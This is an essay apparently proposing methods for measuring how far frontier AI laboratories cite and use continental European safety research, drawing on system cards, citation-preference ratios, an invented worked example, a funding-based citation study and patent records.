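Imagine that researchers in Zurich publish a way to detect when a model is lying, along with a set of test questions. A laboratory could refer to their work in four ways, listed here from weakest to strongest:

| What the laboratory does | What this proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Background mention: lists the paper among earlier work on honesty | Someone on the team knew of the paper | Whether anyone read it closely |
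| Comparison: reports how its own detector does against the Zurich one | The team saw the method as a serious alternative | Whether the laboratory ever adopted it |
| Use of a dataset or test: runs the Zurich questions on a new model | The team relied on the work to measure something | Whether the score affected a decision |
| Documented change: explains that it altered a model or safeguard because of the Zurich results | The research affected what the company built | Whether the company would have made the change anyway |

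Comparisons between methods can be weaker evidence than they appear. Researchers sometimes copy a rival method's score from an earlier paper instead of running the method themselves, and they tend to publish comparisons in which their own method scores higher.

Some uses of a test also matter more than others. A test that decides whether a company may release a model matters more than one that supplies one score among forty. The effort a laboratory puts into a test can show that it took the test seriously. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, runs to more than 200 pages and covers dozens of tests. For one of them, a set of 71 theoretical physics problems, Anthropic had experts correct the wording of 31.

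Documented changes are probably rare, because a company has to state both what it changed and why. The same card gives one example, in which Anthropic says it restricted the web tool available to the model in one test after its own testing revealed a security weakness. If a paper from Prague had prompted the change, this would be clear evidence that continental research had changed a laboratory's practice.

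European influence can also reach a laboratory through the law. Anthropic's compliance framework covers both the EU AI Act's code of practice for general-purpose models and a Californian law, and the company engages outside testers under it. This affects how the company handles safety, but it isn't evidence that the company uses European research. Such evidence would have to show that a particular study shaped a requirement in the code and that the requirement changed what Anthropic did.

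### Tracing the references

A study of uptake could work like this:

1. Collect every research paper, system card and risk report that the chosen laboratories published in a fixed period.
2. Extract the references, including links and any tests that the text names without a formal reference. Merge different versions of the same work.
3. Match the authors of each cited work to countries, using the addresses printed on the paper. Treat continental Europe as one unit.
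4. Set aside works with a co-author at a frontier laboratory.
5. Have two people code the purpose of each remaining reference as background, comparison, use of a test or documented change, without seeing the cited authors' names or countries. If a laboratory cites a work for several reasons, keep the strongest.
6. Compare the continent's share of the references with the share you would expect from its output.

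The collection should include risk reports because system cards rely on them. In both the Fable 5.1 card and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic bases its assessment of alignment risk partly on a separate report from August 2026. A study limited to the cards would miss any outside research that Anthropic cites in that report.

The laboratories also publish cards often, and successive cards reuse many of the same tests. Anthropic dated the Fable 5.1 card 1 September 2026 and the Opus 5.5 card 22 September, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed on 9 November. If a laboratory adopts a test from Zurich and reports it in three cards, a study should count that as one decision to use the test. It could record the number of cards separately, since a test that a company keeps for a year is probably more useful to it than one it drops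 after a month.

The test should exclude works with laboratory co-authors because a company citing its own staff is little evidence that outsiders influence it. This rule should cover co-authors from all frontier laboratories, not only the one doing the citing. Otherwise, a paper by Anthropic and ETH Zurich would count as outside research whenever Google DeepMind cited it.

For the comparison with output, the formulas are:

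- Expected references = references examined × continent's share of the papers that the laboratories could have cited
- Preference ratio = actual references ÷ expected references

A ratio of 1 means the laboratories cite continental work as often as its volume would predict. Choosing the papers they could have cited is difficult. Comparing a laboratory's references on language model alignment with all safety papers under ETO's broad definition would make German research look neglected, because many of the German papers are about cars, robots or medical images. The comparison group should cover the same subjects and years as the references and exclude papers with laboratory co-authors, as the references do.

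### An invented example

Suppose a study collects 400 references, and 60 of them are to works from continental Europe. Of those 60, 15 are to works with a laboratory co-author, 30 are background mentions, 10 are to tests that the laboratories used, and 5 are to results that changed a method.

The continent's share is 60 of the 400 references, or 15%. Excluding works with laboratory co-authors leaves 45 of the 60. Such works also have to be excluded from the 400, because the laboratories cite their own staff in the United States and the UK too. If 100 of the 400 references have a laboratory co-author, the continent's share is 45 ÷ 300, which is still 15%.

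Now suppose that the continent wrote 12% of the papers that the laboratories could have cited. (Germany, France and Italy have about 8.5% of the Almanac's safety articles between them, before removing joint papers.) The two ways of calculating the ratio give opposite results:

- Correct: 45 ÷ (300 × 0.12) = 45 ÷ 36 = 1.25
- Incorrect: 45 ÷ (400 × 0.12) = 45 ÷ 48 = 0.94

The incorrect version suggests that the laboratories slightly neglect continental research, when they cite it 25% more than expected. But with 300 references, the margin of error on the 15% is about 4 percentage points, so the laboratories might have no preference.

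The purposes of the citations are more informative, but only if the study also codes the references to other regions. Here is how the full table might look:

| Purpose | Continental Europe | Elsewhere | Continental share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background mention | 30 | 150 | 17% |
| Comparison with a method | 0 | 40 | 0% |
| Use of a dataset or test | 10 | 50 | 17% |
| Documented change | 5 | 15 | 25% |
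| Total | 45 | 255 | 15% |

A third of the continental references show that a laboratory used the work (15 of 45), compared with about a quarter of the others (65 of 255). The continent's 25% share of documented changes rests on only five of 20 references, and a region that wrote 12% of the papers would get at least five by chance about one time in 12. Chance is a less likely explanation for the continent's having none of the 40 comparisons, since the probability of that is less than 1%. If real data looked like this, they would suggest that the laboratories take tests from continental Europe but don't regard its methods as rivals to their own.

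Coding mistakes could easily distort the count of documented changes because the table has 180 background mentions and only 20 changes. If the coders wrongly marked 5% of the background mentions as changes, they would add nine false changes to the 20, and almost a third of the new total would be wrong. Two people should therefore read the full passage behind every apparent change and look for the company's own explanation of why it made the change.

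It's better to report the numbers for the four purposes separately than to combine them in one score. If a background mention scored one point and a change scored ten, for example, five changes would count for more than all 30 background mentions. But the data give no more support for scoring a change at ten points than at three or a hundred.

The 15 works with laboratory co-authors should also have their own row instead of being left out. A doctoral student might develop a method in Zurich, bring it to a laboratory during an internship and publish it with colleagues there. If the company then adopts it, continental research has had the kind of influence the study is meant to detect. If all 15 led to changes, the continent's total would rise from 5 to 20.

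### What a system card cites

Real system cards have far fewer references than this example. Judging by the numbering, the first 169 pages of the Fable 5.1 card, which cover dangerous capabilities, safeguards, alignment and model welfare, contain only 13 footnotes. Anthropic also links to other documents in the text, often its own policies. With so few references, one or two continental ones could double the continent's share of a card, so a study would need to pool many cards to get meaningful percentages.

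The next eight footnotes, on pages 170 to 184, all refer to tests of the model's abilities. They cover six tests, two of which have two footnotes each. The companies Proximal, Cursor, Perplexity and Surge AI created four of the six. A fifth, Humanity's Last Exam, has 2,500 difficult questions and hundreds of authors around the world. Under full counting, a reference like this would raise Europe's total but provide little information about its research groups.

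The clearest continental case in the card is ArXivMath, which is mentioned without a footnote. ArXivMath is a set of research-level mathematics problems that the MathArena project takes each month from the abstracts of new papers. MathArena is usually credited to researchers at ETH Zurich, though Anthropic's description of the test doesn't mention this. Anthropic ran its model on the 49 problems from June 2026 and took competing models' scores from MathArena's public leaderboard.

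This counts as use of a test, but the test measures mathematical ability. Its use shows that a frontier laboratory uses AI research from continental Europe, but doesn't show that the laboratory uses safety research from there.

The MathArena case also shows that extracting only footnotes with a program isn't enough, and searching the text for institutions' names wouldn't help either. Anthropic names Stanford as the leader of a test of scientific computing tasks and lists advisers from MIT, Princeton, the University of Washington and the company Genentech. The search would find those American institutions and miss Zurich. Someone has to look up who made each test, including those in the safety chapters, such as MASK for honesty and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering.

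Outside testers can be even harder to identify. In the summary of the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic says that METR, an American organisation, tested the model's ability to do AI research. In the corresponding part of the Opus 5.5 summary, it mentions external testing but doesn't name the testers. Researchers should check the detailed chapters and, if the testers aren't named there, ask the company, because running a test for a laboratory is a more direct contribution than being cited by one.

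### Evidence from industry funding

A larger study gives some indication of whom companies cite, although it classifies research by who funded it rather than where it came from. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) used the Scopus database to collect about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences, along with the citations to and from them. They sorted the papers into three groups by acknowledged funding: industry, public or non-profit, and none. Most of their analysis covers 2018 to 2022.

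Their citation preference ratio works in the same way as the ratio in the invented example:

- Expected citations to a group = all citations × (the group's papers ÷ all papers)
- Citation preference ratio = actual citations to the group ÷ expected citations

A group's citation ratio is its share of citations divided by its share of papers. If industry funded 10% of papers and these received 15% of citations, the ratio would be 1.5. Gnewuch and Ruas found that the ratio for industry-funded papers rose from 2019 and passed 1 by 2021, so AI researchers were citing these papers more than expected from their number. The same ratio, calculated for regions instead of funding groups, would measure whether laboratories favour American, British or continental work.

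To see whether each group favours its own papers, Gnewuch and Ruas used a second measure:

Relative prominence = share of a group's citations that go to a target group − average of that share across all three groups

The share of citations going to other industry-funded papers was 2 percentage points higher in industry-funded papers than the average across all three groups. That average includes the industry-funded papers themselves, which makes the difference look smaller. Compared with the average of the other two groups alone, the difference was about 3 points.

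Gnewuch and Ruas describe industry-funded research as increasingly insular, but this result supports that only modestly. Publicly funded researchers and researchers without funding favoured their own groups' papers even more, each by more than 2 points. The finding looks more like a general habit of citing people who work in similar conditions than like a closed circle of technology companies.

Their figures on citation impact need some care too. They report that 12% of industry-funded papers have a high impact, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of unfunded ones. These percentages match each group's h5-index divided by its number of papers. An h5-index of 570 means that 570 papers from the last five years have at least 570 citations each. The bar is therefore different for each group:

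| Funding | Papers | h5-index | h5-index ÷ papers | Median citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 4,801 | 570 | 12% | 86 |
| Public or non-profit | 25,190 | 893 | 4% | 44 |
| None | 19,820 | 380 | 2% | 10 |

An industry-funded paper needed 570 citations to count as high-impact, while a publicly funded one needed 893. Using a single threshold would make industry's lead look smaller. Medians are a better guide, and industry-funded papers are still well ahead by that measure. But funding explains little of the variation between individual papers. Gnewuch and Ruas report a correlation of 0.133 and interpret it as 13.3% of the variance. The share of variance is normally the square of the correlation, which in this case is less than 2%.

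Industry-funded papers also cite slightly newer work. Their references are 4.79 years old on average, compared with 4.92 for papers with public or non-profit funding and just over 5 for unfunded papers. The gap between the first two groups is about seven weeks, far too small to put one region at a disadvantage. If anything, a preference for recent work would help Germany a little, since its safety output has grown faster than that of the US.

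The age of references in all three groups matters more for a study of uptake, because AI papers most often cite work from two years earlier. The comparison group of papers that a laboratory could have cited in 2026 should therefore come mostly from the years just before. Weighting every year since 2019 equally would make the expected number of German references too low, because the American lead was larger in the early years.

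### What carries over to frontier laboratories

The method can be applied here more readily than the numbers, because funding is a poor proxy for a laboratory's own research. A university group with a grant from Nvidia counts as industry-funded, while a paper by laboratory staff could count as unfunded if it doesn't acknowledge their employer for paying their salaries. This might help explain why the citation preference ratio for unfunded papers stayed above the one for industry-funded papers until 2022, even though unfunded papers have by far the lowest median citations.

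The data also end just before safety research began to grow rapidly at the big machine learning conferences. Gnewuch and Ruas replaced one of these, NeurIPS, with another conference because their version of Scopus didn't include it. They also found that industry's share of papers fell from 11% in 2020 to 9% in 2022, and suggest that companies were shifting to preprints and their own websites. If that's right, the laboratories' conference papers have become a less complete record of what their researchers read.

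Frontier laboratories probably cite one another more than a neutral reader would, since every group in the study favoured its own kind. This would disadvantage continental Europe because most leading laboratories are American or, in DeepMind's case, based in London. But the study can't show by how much. A preference of 2 or 3 points among thousands of companies' grant recipients could be much larger among a few laboratories that hire from one another.

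The study's one European result is that the EU's Horizon 2020 programme is the most frequently mentioned funder in the citation network, with 3% of all funder mentions. A British research council and the German Research Foundation follow with 1.8% each. European public money supports a lot of work near the centre of AI research. This isn't evidence that companies use the work, because the network includes papers up to two citations away from the conference papers, in both directions. Horizon 2020 also funded researchers in the UK, so its 3% doesn't represent only continental research.

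Gnewuch and Ruas don't break down citations by country. Neither do Strauss and colleagues, and the universities in their sample are all American. Both studies support the view that company research gets a lot of attention, but neither can show what share of a frontier laboratory's references goes to continental Europe. To find that share, a study would have to count the laboratory's references.

### Citations without use, and use without citations

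Even a complete count of the laboratories' references would include work they cited but never used, and leave out work they used without citing it.

Some citations are courtesies and don't show that the research was used. Authors often list a dozen related papers in an introduction, sometimes because they expect someone they cite to review their work. Coding each reference by purpose separates out most of these citations as background mentions.

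A laboratory might cite a defence from Munich only to report that it failed. The laboratory hasn't adopted the defence, but the work can still have influenced it, for example if the failure led it to protect its models differently. Coders should therefore record whether the laboratory accepted or rejected the result separately from the purpose of the citation. A rejected method would then count as a documented change if it led to a new safeguard, and as a comparison if the laboratory tried it and did nothing further.

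The rule about co-authors also misses personal connections. A professor in Zurich may have no laboratory affiliation but have a former student at Anthropic who cites her out of loyalty, or because he knows her papers best. A stricter rule could exclude work by anyone who had worked at a frontier laboratory, or published with the citing authors, in the previous three years. Because the field is so small, this would remove a lot of good research, probably more from Berkeley than from Zurich. Reporting the results with and without the stricter rule would show whether Europe's share depends on it.

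Use without citation is harder to detect. An engineer can take a method from a free software library without reading the paper behind it. A new employee can bring an idea from a previous job, and its origin may later be forgotten. According to Strauss and colleagues, companies also increasingly keep research findings internal and tie research teams closely to product teams. A result that improves a product may then never appear in a paper with a reference list.

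The best evidence would be inside the companies, where outsiders can't see it. Strauss and colleagues point out that only the companies have their fine-tuning data, internal test results and safety incident reports. They want outside researchers to have structured access to such information, with legal protection where disclosure could expose a company to lawsuits. A study of uptake would need much less. If each system card listed the outside results that had changed the model or its safeguards, a reader could count the European ones in a few minutes.

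Without such a list, interviews could give a rough idea of how much the references miss. Suppose the references reveal 15 uses of continental work, as in the invented example, and interviews with laboratory staff reveal 12, of which six are also among the 15. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from two overlapping samples in the same way:

Estimated total = uses found in references × uses found in interviews ÷ uses found in both

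This gives 15 × 12 ÷ 6, or 30 uses. The two methods found 21 different ones between them, so around nine remain hidden. The estimate assumes that a use in the references is no more likely than any other to come up in an interview. In practice, people probably remember the papers they cited, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. With so few cases, a change of two or three in the overlap would also change the total a lot, so the estimate is better for judging whether the hidden share is small or large than for giving an exact number.

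Missing uses may also be more common for one region than for the other. Laboratory staff in San Francisco may pick up ideas from Berkeley over lunch and never cite them, which would hide the hubs' influence. But they may also feel more obliged to credit people they meet regularly, which would hide the continent's influence. If the laboratories cited 60% of the results they used from the hubs but only 40% of those from the continent, the ratio of hub to continental results would be 1.5 times as high in the references as in actual use.

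### Patents as another trace

Patents can contain work that never appears in a company's research papers. A patent application lists earlier work relevant to the invention, which can include academic papers. The Lens, one of the sources of ETO's corpus, records these citations. A researcher could use it to find patents that cite European safety papers and belong to frontier laboratories or their parent companies.

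A citation in a patent has a different purpose from one in a paper. Applicants cite earlier work largely to show how their invention differs from it, and patent examiners add references that the inventors may never have seen. American patents mark the examiner's references, so a study can remove them. Examiners at the European Patent Office also grade the documents they find, with one grade for a document that could by itself show that the invention isn't new and another for general background. If a European research group's paper receives the first grade, the group got close to the same idea earlier, but the company didn't necessarily learn it from them.

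The text of the patent is therefore more useful than the list of references. If the inventors describe a method from Zurich and explain how they modified it, that is strong evidence that the method influenced the invention. It doesn't prove that the company uses the method, because companies patent many things they never put into a product.

Patent data also lag behind research use. Patent offices normally publish applications 18 months after filing, so most applications from 2026 won't be public until the second half of 2027 or the first half of 2028. Companies differ in how much they patent. An engineering company like Bosch depends heavily on patents, while a young AI laboratory may prefer to keep a safety method secret, since an application has to explain how the invention works. Finding no Anthropic patents that cite research from Zurich would therefore be very weak evidence that Anthropic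 doesn't use it.
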